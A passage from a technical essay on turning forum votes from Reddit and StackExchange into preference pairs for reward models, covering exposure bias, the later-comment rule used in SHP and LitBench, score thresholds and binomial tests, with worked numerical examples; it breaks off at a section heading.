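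A low average voting rate doesn't guarantee that the condition holds, even on a large forum where most people who open a thread probably vote on nothing. Suppose 10,000 people read H and K, and only 100 of them ever vote on anything. If those 100 upvote H 60% of the time and K 30% of the time, H gets 60 upvotes and K gets 30. Across all readers, the upvote rates are only 0.006 and 0.003. But the 9,900 who never vote provide no evidence about preference, and the odds among the other 100 are still 3.5 to 1.

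The relevant rate is how often an active voter upvotes the answers they read. Even an enthusiastic voter probably upvotes only a small share of the comments in a thread with hundreds, but the same person may well upvote both answers on a question with two good ones.

### Approving an answer and preferring it

Even complete voting records would show only which answers people approved of. Readers who upvote an answer judge it against their own standard, while a preference requires comparing it with another answer. Lambert's lecture similarly distinguishes ratings of one response in isolation from rankings of responses against each other. He says almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings and keeps ratings as extra information. Forum votes are closer to ratings, and converting them into pairs turns them into rankings.

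A ratio of votes can favor one answer when most voters prefer the other. Suppose 100 people read both H and K. Fifty-five like both answers enough to upvote them, but all 55 think K is better. Ten upvote only H, and the other 35 upvote neither. H finishes with 65 upvotes and K with 55, so the label marks H as preferred, although 55 of the 65 people who voted would choose K in a direct comparison. The Rasch calculation gives the same wrong result because it discards the 55 who upvoted both and keeps the ten who upvoted only H.

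To avoid this, the builder has to assume that people upvote answers and choose between them according to the same utility. Under this assumption, readers who upvote both answers prefer one to the other at the same odds as readers who upvote only one. The experiment by Wainer and colleagues supports the assumption for five carefully selected items. Whether it holds for forum answers is unknown and can't be determined from vote totals.

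Readers must also apply the same threshold to both answers. Many people probably upvote a joke more readily than a long explanation because they expect less of it. Suppose a joke and an explanation have the same utility, but readers' threshold for jokes is 0.69 lower. Among readers who upvote only one of the two, twice as many will upvote the joke. The thresholds no longer cancel, so a reward model could learn the difference as extra reward for jokes.

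Andrich similarly distinguishes a judge's general mood, which affects all items equally and cancels out, from a judge's taste for a particular item, which does not cancel. He expected such tastes to be less of a problem with test items. Forum answers seem much more exposed to them.

A builder who wants to avoid the assumption can train on approvals directly. Lambert mentions Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels on single responses and needs no pairs. Forum votes would still need a correction for exposure.

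### How close the two sites come

The log of a score ratio estimates a utility difference only if the two answers had equal exposure, voters upvote a small share of what they read, nobody downvoted either answer, and voters act independently. Downvotes change the ratio even when both answers receive the same number. If answer H has 200 upvotes, answer K has 100, and each has 50 downvotes, the net scores are 150 and 50, so the ratio rises from 2 to 3.

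Herding undermines both derivations, because readers who follow the displayed score don't vote independently.

| Condition | Reddit | StackExchange |
|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | No view count for each comment | No view count for each answer, but dated votes can remove most of a head start |
| Voters upvote few of the answers they read | Plausible in very long threads | Doubtful when a question has two or three good answers |
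| No downvotes | Comment scores mix upvotes and downvotes | The builder can count upvotes separately |
| Independent voters | Readers usually see the current score | Readers usually see the current score |

StackExchange comes closer overall to meeting the conditions for a vote ratio to measure a preference, mainly because its votes are dated. A dataset builder can therefore use the ratio of upvotes cast after both answers were available instead of the ratio of final scores. Long Reddit threads may come closer to meeting the condition that votes are rare, but their readers are also less likely to have seen any particular pair of comments.

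StackExchange's dates also allow a rough test of the model. Andrich notes that estimated differences between items should stay the same across groups of people who differ systematically, and that comparing random halves of one group proves little. A builder could compute the upvote ratio for answers H and K in the first month after both were posted, and again over the following year. If H leads by two to one in both periods, the same utility gap fits both groups of voters. If K leads in the later period by more than chance would explain, either the voters' judgments differ or the answers' relative exposure has changed.

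## Correcting for time: the rule that a later comment must win

Unequal exposure is the easiest of these faults to suspect, because every archive records when each answer appeared. SHP, SHP-2 and *LitBench* correct for it with the later-comment rule, which keeps a pair only if the later answer has the higher score. The rule requires only scores and posting times, but it discards eight of the ten pairs in the five-comment thread.

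### Why early answers collect votes

An early answer has more time to collect votes and faces little competition at first. Those early votes then move it up the page. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) notes that Stack Overflow typically sorts answers by score, and Reddit also moves high-scoring comments towards the top. More readers look at the top of a page, so a lead of a few votes in the first hour can bring in many more, and herding may add to the lead.

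*Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that early replies on Reddit attract more votes and replies than late ones. This doesn't prove that being early causes the extra votes, since better writers may also be quicker. *The Myopia of Crowds* cites research showing that early answers on Stack Overflow tend to come from users with higher reputations. To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases in which something other than quality decided an item's position.

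*Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* found such a case on Hacker News. It selected articles that entered the site's main ranking within 30 minutes of submission and with exactly 3 upvotes. Each article's starting position then depended on the scores and ages of the other articles at that moment. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third. Hacker News puts 30 articles on a page and few users open the second, so the effect on a single page of comments is probably smaller. The same study estimates that views of posts in several subreddits also fall steeply with position, but without the sudden drop at a page break.

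In August 2009, StackExchange stopped listing tied answers from oldest to newest and began listing them in random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) compared votes on Stack Overflow before and after the change. The older of two tied answers was up to 30% more likely to receive the vote when it was always listed first than when the order was random. The advantage grew with the number of answers, which may explain why an earlier study that apparently pooled all questions found no significant effect.

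With 15 answers visible, the older answer received about 35% of the pair's votes in random order and about 45% when listed first. Random order puts it first half the time, so its share when listed second must have been about 25%. Moving from second place to first therefore multiplies its odds by about 2.5, which is a Bradley-Terry utility gain of 0.90 without any change to the text. Few questions have 15 answers, so this is close to a worst case.

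Burghardt and colleagues also paid people to choose the best answers to real StackExchange questions. Each answer had a random score beside it, and the highest score was at the top. When a question had two answers, people chose the top one 58% of the time, which corresponds to a utility difference of 0.32 if the answers are equally good. When it had eight, they chose one of the top four 68% of the time. Without scores, people still favored the top of a list of eight, but chose the lower of two answers more often. The researchers had no explanation for this.

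Answers in higher positions usually have more early votes, so it is hard to tell whether position or early votes attract later votes. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* separates the two effects on three StackExchange sites using how soon each answer was posted. Its method assumes that, among answerers of similar reputation, posting time affects later votes only through early votes and position. Under that assumption, ordinary regression understates the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9 and overstates the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

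*The Myopia of Crowds* reports that the two best predictors of an answer's votes were its position on the page and its share of all the words on the page. Order of arrival predicted little once the model included the other factors. A head start therefore seems to matter mainly because it lets an answer accumulate votes and move up the page, so subtracting a fixed number of votes per hour would not remove its effect.

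### The argument for the rule

Stanford's data card contrasts SHP with ELI5, an earlier dataset that provides Reddit comments and their scores but doesn't use posting times to infer preferences. The card argues that scores alone aren't enough, because an earlier comment may have won through greater visibility. If the later comment has the higher score, visibility can't explain its lead. Written out, the argument has three steps:

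1. A comment's net votes equal its exposure multiplied by its net vote rate, which is upvotes minus downvotes per reader.
2. The earlier comment had at least as much exposure as the later one.
3. If the later comment nevertheless has more net votes, its net vote rate must be higher.

Let i be the earlier comment and j the later one, with exposures n_i and n_j and net votes S_i and S_j. Then

S_j / n_j ≥ S_j / n_i > S_i / n_i

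The left side is the later comment's rate and the right side is the earlier comment's. The first inequality holds because n_j is no larger than n_i, provided S_j isn't negative. The second holds because S_j is larger than S_i. Reddit's extra point doesn't change the direction, since both comments receive it.

Comments B and C satisfy the rule. If both had the same number of readers, C's rate is 2.28 times B's, as in the Poisson calculation. If B had more readers, the ratio is larger. The ratio of net votes is therefore a lower limit on the ratio of rates for a pair that satisfies the rule.

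The argument is inconclusive when the earlier comment has more net votes. A has more net votes than C, but C would have the higher rate if only half as many people read it. The rule therefore discards the pair.

A second version of the argument doesn't require readers to vote at a constant rate. Suppose B received 15 of its 39 net votes before C appeared and the other 24 afterwards. All of C's 89 votes came in that second period, when readers could see both comments, so C won it by 89 to 24. In general, if the later comment leads overall and the earlier one's score wasn't negative when the later one appeared, the later comment must also lead among votes cast after both existed. This is true even if a thread's first readers are more generous or more hostile than those who follow.

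Both versions concern the votes readers actually cast. A larger group of readers might have voted differently, so a lead of one or two votes can still be luck.

Tied answers on StackExchange allow a rough test of the argument. If two answers have the same positive score, the newer one probably earned it with less exposure, so it should have a higher vote rate and attract more of the following votes. Burghardt and colleagues found that voters favored the newer answer when many answers were visible, but the older one when only two or three were. Many of those ties may have been at 0 or 1, where equal scores are weak evidence about vote rates, or the older answers may have been better. Questions on the network receive almost three answers on average, so the cases that don't fit the argument are common.

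### An error in both data cards

The list of selection rules in Stanford's card reverses the condition. It states that SHP includes the preference "A over B" only if A was written "no later than B" and has the higher score. Taken literally, this rule keeps the pairs that should be excluded under the card's own reasoning. The SHP-2 card repeats the wording.

Other parts of the cards show the intended direction. The `seconds_difference` field records how many seconds later the preferred comment was created than the less preferred one, and it is never negative. SHP-2's sample row has two answers to a question about revealing oneself as an anonymous reviewer. The earlier answer has a score of 2, and the one posted 23,048 seconds (about 6.4 hours) later has a score of 5. The label marks the later answer as preferred.

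Anyone who rebuilds the dataset from the written condition would get almost exactly the wrong set of pairs. In the five-comment thread, the literal wording keeps eight pairs, all of them won by the earlier comment. The intended rule keeps the other two:

| Earlier comment | Later comment | Scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | C | 40 and 90 | Keep, C preferred |
| B | D | 40 and 60 | Keep, D preferred |
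| A | B, C, D or E | 120 against 40, 90, 60 or 4 | Discard all four |
| B | E | 40 and 4 | Discard |
| C | D or E | 90 against 60 or 4 | Discard both |
| D | E | 60 and 4 | Discard |

The highest-scoring comment, A, and the lowest-scoring, E, appear in no pair, so the reward model never trains on them. Under this rule a thread's first comment can only lose, because every rival is later, and its last comment can only win. A was first and had the highest score, so it couldn't lose, and E was last and had the lowest score, so it couldn't win. The thread's only pairs rank two other comments above B.

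### When the later comment had more readers

The most doubtful assumption in the argument is that the earlier comment had at least as much exposure. An earlier comment has more time to be seen, but readers may not scroll far enough to see it. Suppose few people visited the thread in its first hour, so B attracted little notice and other comments pushed it down the page. C then appeared just as traffic surged, and a few quick votes put it near the top. If 1,000 people read B and 3,000 read C, their vote rates are 3.9% and 3.0%. The rule labels C as preferred even though a larger share of B's readers voted for it.

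In the Hacker News result, articles with the same early votes received very different amounts of attention depending on where they started, which suggests that a later comment could easily overtake an earlier one in exposure. Rankings that favor recent items can also give newer ones more readers. Reddit's post ranking deliberately penalizes age, and sorting comments by newest has the same effect. None of these studies measures how often a later comment gets more exposure than an earlier one, so the rule's error rate is unknown.

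Early downvotes can also undermine the shared-time version of the argument. Suppose B received a net −20 votes before C appeared and +59 after, for its total of 39. If C had 49 votes instead of 89, it would lead overall by 49 to 39 but would have lost the shared period by 49 to 59. This is probably rare on Reddit, where Jaech, Zayats and colleagues (2015), in *Talking to the crowd*, found that only 5% of comments scored below the starting point of 1. However, that figure doesn't include comments that recovered from an early drop.

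### When scores are negative

The rule can mislabel a pair when both scores are negative, even if the exposure assumption holds. Suppose an earlier answer has 1,000 readers and a net vote rate of −0.01, so it scores −10. A later answer has 200 readers and a rate of −0.02, so it scores −4. The later answer scores higher only because it had less time to collect downvotes, but the rule labels it as preferred even though readers disliked it twice as much.

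The inequality fails here because dividing a negative number by a smaller exposure makes it more negative. If the earlier answer had at least as much exposure, the valid labels depend on the signs of the two net votes:

| Net votes | When the higher score proves a higher vote rate |
|---|---|
| Both positive | When the higher-scoring answer is later |
| One positive, one negative | Always |
| Both negative | When the higher-scoring answer is earlier |

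If one answer scores +6 and another −3, the first is preferred however many people read each, because its net votes per reader are positive and the other's are negative. The later-comment rule therefore discards valid pairs whenever the positive answer came first. When both scores are negative, a builder should reverse the rule and require the earlier answer to win, because an earlier answer with the higher score collected fewer net downvotes despite at least as much exposure.

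SHP's minimum comment score avoids the problem on Reddit, but SHP-2's StackExchange data can contain pairs like the one at −10 and −4. Gao and colleagues handle negative scores more safely by letting a reply with more downvotes than upvotes lose a pair but never win one. This loses some valid pairs of two negatively scored replies, but it prevents a disliked reply from being labeled as preferred.

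### Every surviving winner is late

The later-comment rule also breaks the assumption of ignorable selection, because a pair enters the data only if the later comment wins. A program that always chose the later comment, without using the text, would be right about every pair in the dataset.

A reward model normally doesn't see posting times, but it may infer them from the text. Take two answers to one question, x and y. Among the pairs that survive the rule, the odds that the label prefers y are

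[P(y is later) / P(x is later)] × [P(y wins if later) / P(x wins if later)]

The first fraction reflects timing, as far as the two texts reveal it, and the second reflects votes. Suppose the answers are equally good, but y begins with "As others have said", which makes it three times as likely as the other answer to be the later one. The second fraction is 1, so y is the preferred answer in the surviving labels by three to one. A reward model trained on many such pairs would learn to add log 3 ≈ 1.10 to the reward of any answer with that opening.

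Labeling every pair by score produces the opposite bias. If the head start triples the earlier answer's odds of winning, y wins 25% of the time when it is later and 75% of the time when it is earlier, for an overall rate of 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. The model would learn a penalty of 0.51 for the phrase. In this example, the later-comment rule replaces that penalty with a reward about twice as large. The reward would be the same if the head start had no effect on votes, because it comes entirely from the selection.

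Other signs of lateness may be harder to notice than a stock phrase. Later answers may be longer because they took longer to write, correct earlier ones, or mention events that happened after the question. *LitBench* reports that after its filters, including the later-comment rule, the winning story was the longer one in 65.25% of pairs. This could be because readers prefer longer stories or because longer stories arrive later, and the figure alone doesn't show which. A dataset builder can test the finished labels for these signs.

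Even if the text contains no sign of timing, selection distorts the strength of preferences. Suppose y would beat x at odds of two to one in a fair contest, and a head start triples the earlier answer's odds.

- If y is later, its odds fall to 2/3, so it wins with probability 0.40.
- If x is later, its odds fall from 1/2 to 1/6, so it wins with probability 0.14.

If both orders are equally common, the remaining pairs favor y by 0.40 to 0.14, or 2.8 to one instead of two to one. With a larger head start, the ratio approaches four to one, the square of the true odds. The better answer still wins more often, so the ranking stays correct, but the reward model learns reward gaps that are too wide. The size of the distortion depends on the head start, which varies between pairs, so a single rescaling of the rewards can't undo it.

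The rule also removes evidence about quality. If experienced users tend to answer first, as the research on Stack Overflow suggests, many early answers win because they are better. The rule discards those wins and keeps only the pairs in which the earlier answer lost.

### What LitBench's comparison shows

*LitBench* offers some evidence that correcting for time helps. Before applying the later-comment rule, it removed stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose upvotes differed by less than 25%. Because the winners were usually longer, it then removed pairs until the longer story won as often as it lost. It applied all these steps separately to the training and test data.

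LitBench tested these filters by training versions of the same one-billion-parameter reward model on differently filtered data. Without pairing by time, accuracy on the LitBench test set levelled off at 65%. With time-based pairing but no balancing for length, it levelled off at 70%, and the model strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs. The model trained on the fully filtered data did better than either, although it had only 43,827 pairs to train on.

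The five-point gain may overstate the benefit of the later-comment rule, because the test favors models trained with that rule. In every test pair, the winner is the later story. A model trained without the rule may have learned to score features of early stories highly, which lowers its accuracy on this test even if readers do like those features. A model trained with the rule can gain accuracy by recognizing late stories. The training sets also differed in size and filtering. The one without time-based pairing had 395,000 pairs and a minimum of 10 upvotes per story, while the one with it had 1.03 million pairs and no such minimum.

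A fairer test would ask people to read both stories side by side and would include pairs that the earlier story won. Until someone runs that test, LitBench's result shows only that the rule helps a model predict labels made with the same rule, but not that it helps the model predict what readers prefer.

### Other ways to correct for time

Three other methods allow either answer to win. They differ mainly in the data they require:

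| Method | Labels from the five-comment thread | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| Later-comment rule | C over B, D over B | Scores and posting times |
| Pairing within one hour | A over B, A over C, C over B | Scores and posting times |
| Counting votes cast after both answers existed | Up to ten | A date for every vote |
| Modelling exposure | Up to ten | Repeated records of votes and page positions |

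Gao and colleagues compare only replies to the same comment that were posted within an hour of each other. Even with this limit, they obtained 40.7 million vote-labeled pairs from Reddit data for 2011 and 2012, so a large forum can supply plenty of pairs posted close together. The time limit doesn't depend on which reply won, so selection remains ignorable at this step. Their minimum gap between scores affects selection separately.

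The method returns A to the data, but an hour is a long time in a young thread. A led C by 119 net votes to 89 and was posted exactly an hour earlier. If A gained more than 30 net votes in that hour, C gained more than A while both were posted. An hour's gap between two comments posted the next day would probably matter much less. A limit that starts at a few minutes and widens as the thread ages would suit the way votes arrive better than a fixed one.

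Jaech and colleagues show that comparing comments posted close together reduces the problem without eliminating it. They took lists of ten comments posted consecutively within a short window and tried to predict which would finish with the highest score. Across six subreddits, random guessing was right 15% to 19% of the time, rather than 10%, because ties are common. A model using only timing and reply structure was right 22% to 31% of the time. Some of the improvement may come from the replies, but it suggests that posting order still matters within the window. Adding features of the text and author made the predictions slightly worse on AskMen and worldnews.

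Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that social influence and differences in visibility may still affect their pairs. As a separate check, they had five people judge each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies. This removes the effects of timing and displayed scores, but it requires paying for the judgments that votes were meant to replace.

Counting only the votes cast after both answers existed removes the head start directly, as it did for the StackExchange answers F and G, and can recover pairs that the later-comment rule discards. If A had received 50 of its 119 net votes before C appeared, C would win the shared period by 89 to 69. If A had received only 10, A would win by 109 to 89.

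In practice the method works only for StackExchange answers posted on different days. It also doesn't remove the advantage that the earlier answer gained from its first votes. An answer that already has 50 votes when the shared period begins is probably at the top of the page, with its score visible to everyone. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* measures this effect. It takes an answer's score and position when the question has received between 5% and 30% of its eventual votes, and estimates how they affect later votes.

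Because of the carry-over, a win for the later answer in the shared period is stronger evidence than a win for the earlier one. A cautious builder could require the earlier answer to win by more than position is likely to explain. The worst case on Stack Overflow suggests a margin of about 2.5 to one when many answers are visible, and a smaller margin should be enough when there are only two or three. This rule still treats earlier and later answers unequally, so it doesn't fully restore ignorable selection, but it lets clear wins by early answers into the data.

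**Modelling exposure.** A statistical model can estimate how many readers each position brings and divide it out. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* does this for posts, using votes and positions recorded every ten minutes for about two weeks. Its basic model treats the number of votes on an item in each ten-minute interval as a Poisson count with mean

exp(position term + quality term)

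The model can separate the item term from the position term because each item appears in several positions over time and each position holds many items. A fuller version adds a term for the item's age, to allow for fading interest, and one for the logarithm of its current score, to allow for herding.

The quality term is the logarithm of a vote rate, which was also the utility in the Poisson derivation of the Bradley-Terry model. The difference between two quality terms therefore estimates the difference in utility, at least for upvotes. Suppose A receives 30 upvotes in an interval at the top of the page, while C receives 20 from a position with half as many views. C would have received 40 at the top, so the odds favor C by 40 to 30, and the Bradley-Terry probability that C is preferred is 0.57. A soft label could record this probability.

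The study tested its approach on MusicLab, an experiment in which people chose songs to download. In eight versions of the site, songs appeared in order of popularity with their download counts. In a ninth, their order was random and the counts were hidden. Estimates from the first eight versions predicted downloads in the ninth well, except that all the predictions were too low by roughly the same factor. This error hardly matters for preference pairs, because a common factor cancels when one rate is divided by another.

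On Reddit and Hacker News, where no such control exists, the model explained 52% to 65% of the variation in votes it hadn't seen. The effects of position and score were also hard to separate. For r/news and r/pics, the fuller version of the model implied that positions 200 to 300 received more views than the top 50, so the study left out the score term for those subreddits. About 5,000 articles reached Hacker News during the study, but only 1,500 entered the main ranking. The rest went unnoticed and produced too few observations to estimate their quality.

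For existing preference datasets, the larger obstacle is that archives of Reddit comments don't record a comment's position every ten minutes. Someone building a dataset with those positions would have to start collecting threads while people are still voting. StackExchange votes are dated, so the order of answers can be roughly reconstructed for the end of each day, but not during the day.

The study's estimates also suggest that uncorrected scores partly reflect quality. On the sites it examined, the rank correlation between estimated quality and final score was between 0.54 and 0.80. These figures apply to posts that received a fair amount of attention, and the correlation may be lower for comments. Still, they make it harder to justify discarding every pair that an earlier answer won.

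For an ordinary Reddit archive, the realistic options are the later-comment rule and pairing by time. Pairing by time seems the better default because its remaining bias shrinks as the window narrows, while the later-comment rule makes the later comment win every pair at any window. A builder can choose the window by checking how often the later comment wins. If it wins 35% of pairs posted within an hour and 48% of those posted within ten minutes, the narrower window has removed most of the early advantage. The rate needn't reach 50%, since the people who answer first may write slightly better answers.

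## Setting a score threshold

After the correction for time, two pairs remain from the five-comment thread, C over B (90 to 40) and D over B (60 to 40). Two equally good answers rarely get equal votes, so some leads don't reflect a difference in quality. Most builders therefore require a minimum lead, or threshold, before they label a pair. The threshold can be a score ratio, a score difference, a minimum number of votes or a set of logarithmic bins.

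### Ratios in the published recipes

In the SHP data card, Stanford suggests that users train only on pairs above a certain score ratio, such as 2, because a large ratio provides a stronger signal. SHP itself includes pairs with much smaller leads.

Later recipes applied this advice as a fixed filter. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) keeps SHP pairs with a ratio above 2 and at most five pairs per post, which leaves 93,301 pairs. In a guide to training reward models, Xiong, Dong and Yang (2024) report 109,526 pairs with the same two limits and 55,916 with only one pair per post. SHP has 385,000 pairs, but these recipes also limit the pairs per post, so their totals don't show how many pairs the ratio alone removes.

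Requiring a score ratio "above 2" rather than "2 or more" makes a difference for low scores. SHP's comments score at least 2, so the smallest pair that satisfies "2 or more" is 4 to 2, while "above 2" requires at least 5 to 2. Many Reddit comments have scores this low, so the choice may affect many pairs.

*LitBench* is one of two other recipes that accept much smaller leads. It requires a gap of at least 25% of the winner's upvotes, so the winner must have at least 1.33 times as many upvotes as the loser. The paper's figures confirm that the percentage is of the winner's upvotes. Every story has at least 10 upvotes and the lowest winner has 14, whereas a gap of 25% of the loser's upvotes would have allowed winners with 13.

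Rosset and colleagues apply their threshold to questions instead of pairs. They kept 905,000 StackExchange questions that had at least two answers, at least one answer with positive upvotes, and at least one pair in which one answer had 30% more upvotes than the other. A question whose answers have 50, 21 and 20 upvotes passes because 50 is more than 30% above 21. The pair with 21 and 20 upvotes can still be used, because their rule for forming pairs requires only that the preferred answer have more upvotes.

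### Differences and minimum votes

A difference threshold requires a lead of a fixed number of points, which suits ratings on a fixed scale. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), which trains models on human ratings of creative responses, tried several minimum gaps and chose 5 points to balance removing annotator noise against keeping subtle preferences.

According to Stanford's card, busier subreddits and posts produce higher scores, so the same score difference can mean very different things. For example, *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) includes an SHP pair with scores of 142 and 140, a ratio of about 1.01. A pair with scores of 4 and 2 has the same difference but a ratio of 2.

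Kim and colleagues also report the distribution of score differences in SHP. A quarter of the pairs differ by 2 points or less, the next quarter by up to 7, and the top quarter by between 27 and 43,000. Requiring a difference of at least 27 would keep about a quarter of the data, mostly from busy threads. A ratio threshold is less sensitive to traffic because doubling a thread's readership should roughly double both vote counts and leave their ratio unchanged.

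A minimum number of votes removes answers that too few people judged. LitBench requires at least 10 upvotes per story to limit the noise from small counts. But a minimum doesn't set how far the winner must lead, so recipes combine it with one of the other thresholds. A minimum also removes weak losers more often than weak winners, as SHP's minimum comment score does.

### Logarithmic bins and the accepted answer

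Askell and colleagues use a different method for StackExchange. They give each answer a value:

value = log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest integer, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

Answers with negative upvotes get −1, so "upvotes" here evidently means the net score. Two answers can form a pair only if their values differ. The rounding sorts answers into bins that double in width:

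| Net upvotes | Value before any bonus |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 5 to 10 | 3 |
| 11 to 21 | 4 |
| 22 to 44 | 5 |
| 45 to 89 | 6 |
| 90 to 180 | 7 |

Because it rounds scores, the rule can keep a one-vote lead and discard a 90-vote lead. Answers with 89 and 90 upvotes form a pair because log2(90) = 6.49 rounds down to 6 and log2(91) = 6.51 rounds up to 7. Answers with 90 and 180 upvotes tie because log2(181) = 7.4998 also rounds to 7.

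The same problem occurs in the five-comment thread. Reddit gives every comment one point, which matches the "1 +" in the formula, so one can take the logarithm of each Reddit score directly. A gets 7, C and D get 6, B gets 5 and E gets 2. A and C form a pair, with Reddit scores of 120 and 90, but C and D tie, with 90 and 60, even though C's lead over D is larger both as a ratio and after allowing for the smaller number of votes.

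Over many pairs, the bins act as a threshold with a random element. If 1 + upvotes for one answer is at least double that for the other, the values always differ. At smaller ratios, whether a pair is kept depends on where the bin edges fall. For answers with many votes, a pair with a ratio of r between 1 and 2 is kept with a probability of about log2(r), which is 26% at a ratio of 1.2 and 58% at 1.5. The rule therefore removes some close pairs, but arbitrarily. It also filters least when there are few votes to go on, since answers with 0, 1 and 2 upvotes all have different values and a single vote decides the label.

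The acceptance bonus raises an answer by one bin, which is about the same as doubling its votes. In Bradley-Terry terms, this adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the answer's utility, however many people voted. An accepted answer with 45 upvotes scores 7 and beats an unaccepted answer with 89, which scores 6. The asker's opinion therefore counts about as much as one or two other voters when an answer has one or two upvotes, and about as much as a hundred voters when it has a hundred.

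Giving the asker extra weight is reasonable because the asker knows the problem best, may have tried the solution, and has probably read several of the answers. This makes acceptance one of the closest things on the site to a direct comparison. But the asker could compare only the answers available at the time, and may have different needs from later readers with the same question. Adding the two judgments also makes sense only if they measure the same utility. StackExchange used to pin accepted answers to the top of the page, so acceptance may already have brought in extra votes, in which case the bonus counts acceptance twice.

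### The evidence behind a ratio

A ratio doesn't show how many people voted. Scores of 4 upvotes to 2 and 40 to 20 both give a ratio of 2, but the second lead is far less likely to be due to chance.

The Poisson derivation gives a way to measure this. If two answers have equal exposure and equal upvote rates, each upvote is as likely to go to one as to the other, like a coin toss. A one-sided binomial test calculates the probability that the leading answer would get at least as many upvotes as it did. For 4 to 2, that is the probability of at least four heads in six tosses:

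(15 + 6 + 1) / 64 = 0.34

For 40 to 20, the probability of at least 40 heads in 60 tosses is about 0.007. The same calculation for other pairs shows how differently the thresholds treat them:

| Upvotes | Ratio | Difference | Log-bin values | Binomial probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 0.31 |
| 4 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 2 | 0.34 |
| 40 and 20 | 2 | 20 | 5 and 4 | 0.007 |
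| 90 and 89 | 1.01 | 1 | 7 and 6 | 0.50 |
| 180 and 90 | 2 | 90 | 7 and 7 | Less than one in a million |
| 1,200 and 1,000 | 1.2 | 200 | 10 and 10 | 0.00001 |

A minimum ratio of 2 accepts a vote of 3 to 1, which two equally good answers would produce quite often, and rejects 1,200 to 1,000, which they would almost never produce. LitBench combines a minimum number of upvotes with a ratio, but this only partly solves the problem. The closest pair it permits, 14 upvotes to 10, has a binomial probability of 0.27, not much better than 4 to 2.

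The share of such labels that are wrong depends on how much answers usually differ, so a probability of 0.34 doesn't mean that 34% of them are wrong. Suppose that, before anyone votes, each answer is equally likely to be the better one, and the better answer's share of the upvotes is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%. Then an answer leading 4 to 2 is the better one with probability 0.77, and an answer leading 40 to 20 is the better one with probability 0.995. If most pairs of answers are close in quality, both figures are too high.

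### Rules that use both ratio and count

A builder can use the binomial test itself as the threshold, for example by keeping a pair only if the probability is below 0.05. The ratio this demands falls as the votes increase:

| Loser's upvotes | Winner's upvotes needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 100 | 126 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | About 1,076 | 1.08 |

In the five-comment thread, D has 59 net votes and B has 39. If nobody downvoted either comment, the probability is about 0.03, so the test keeps this pair, which a minimum ratio of 2 would remove.

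An alternative is shrinkage, which pulls ratios from small counts towards 1. Suppose upvote rates vary between answers according to a gamma distribution, a standard choice for positive rates, with shape parameter a. For two answers with equal exposure, the estimated ratio of their rates becomes

(U_i + a) / (U_j + a)

Setting a = 10 means that rates typically vary by about a third around their average. With this value, a ratio of 4 to 2 shrinks to 14/12 = 1.17, 40 to 20 shrinks to 50/30 = 1.67, and 400 to 200 shrinks only to 1.95. A minimum shrunken ratio of 1.5 would reject the first pair and keep the other two. The right value of a depends on how much answers differ in a community, and a builder can estimate it from the spread of votes. Reddit's extra point and the "1 +" in Askell and colleagues' formula have the same effect as a = 1, a very weak correction.

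The two rules disagree about 1,200 to 1,000. The test accepts the pair because the lead is almost certainly not luck, while the ratio rule rejects it because the ratio after shrinkage is about 1.2, below the minimum of 1.5. Which rule is right depends partly on how many people read each answer, because the test protects only against chance. If the leading answer had 20% more readers, that alone would explain its lead, and more votes would only make the wrong label look more certain. A ratio threshold gives some protection against unequal readership, since a ratio of 2 still shows a higher upvote rate unless the winner had at least twice as many readers.

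The evidence suggests that a threshold should allow for position effects. In Burghardt and colleagues' experiment, the 58% preference for the top one of two answers amounts to odds of 1.38 to one, which is more than a 30% lead. For StackExchange, a sensible rule might require a binomial probability below 0.05 and a ratio of at least 1.5, with a higher ratio for questions with many answers. The required ratio can be lower for pairs that satisfy the later-comment rule, because the loser usually had at least as much exposure.

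Herding and downvotes both make the test's probabilities too low. Suppose half of the votes in a 40-to-20 pair came from readers who copied an earlier voter. The 60 votes then contain 30 independent judgments, split 20 to 10, and the probability rises from 0.007 to 0.049. Nobody knows how much copying happens in a typical thread, so a builder should use the probabilities to rank pairs by reliability, not as error rates.

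Downvotes add noise that doesn't show in the net score. If voters are independent, the variance of a net score grows with the total number of votes, so dividing the difference between two scores by the square root of all the votes on both answers gives the difference in standard errors. For scores of 40 and 20 with no downvotes, this is 20 / √60 = 2.6 standard errors. If the leader had reached 40 with 240 upvotes and 200 downvotes, it would be 20 / √460 = 0.9, a difference that chance could easily produce. This calculation is possible with StackExchange's vote records but not with Reddit's comment scores.

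### Zero and negative scores

The ratio of the winner's score to the loser's is useful only when both scores are positive. It is infinite at both 5 to 0 and 500 to 0, although the first lead is only five votes. At 6 to −3 the ratio is −2, so a filter that requires at least 2 would discard a clear preference. At −1 to −10 the ratio is 0.1, and dividing the other way would treat a gap between two disliked answers like a gap between two popular ones.

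SHP avoids zero and negative scores by requiring a minimum comment score of 2. SHP-2 allows negative scores in its StackExchange data, so anyone who applies SHP's advice there needs a separate rule for them. Shrinkage handles zeros (with a = 10, scores of 5 and 0 give a ratio of 15/10 = 1.5), but it fails for sufficiently negative scores. The standardized difference works for any combination of signs when the upvote and downvote counts are available. For example, if an answer at +6 has 8 upvotes and 2 downvotes, and one at −3 has 1 upvote and 4 downvotes, the difference is 9 / √15 = 2.3 standard errors.

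A builder who has only net scores can require a minimum difference between the two scores whenever either is zero or negative. This is crude, but it treats a lead of nine votes as larger than a lead of one.

### Stanford's threshold experiment

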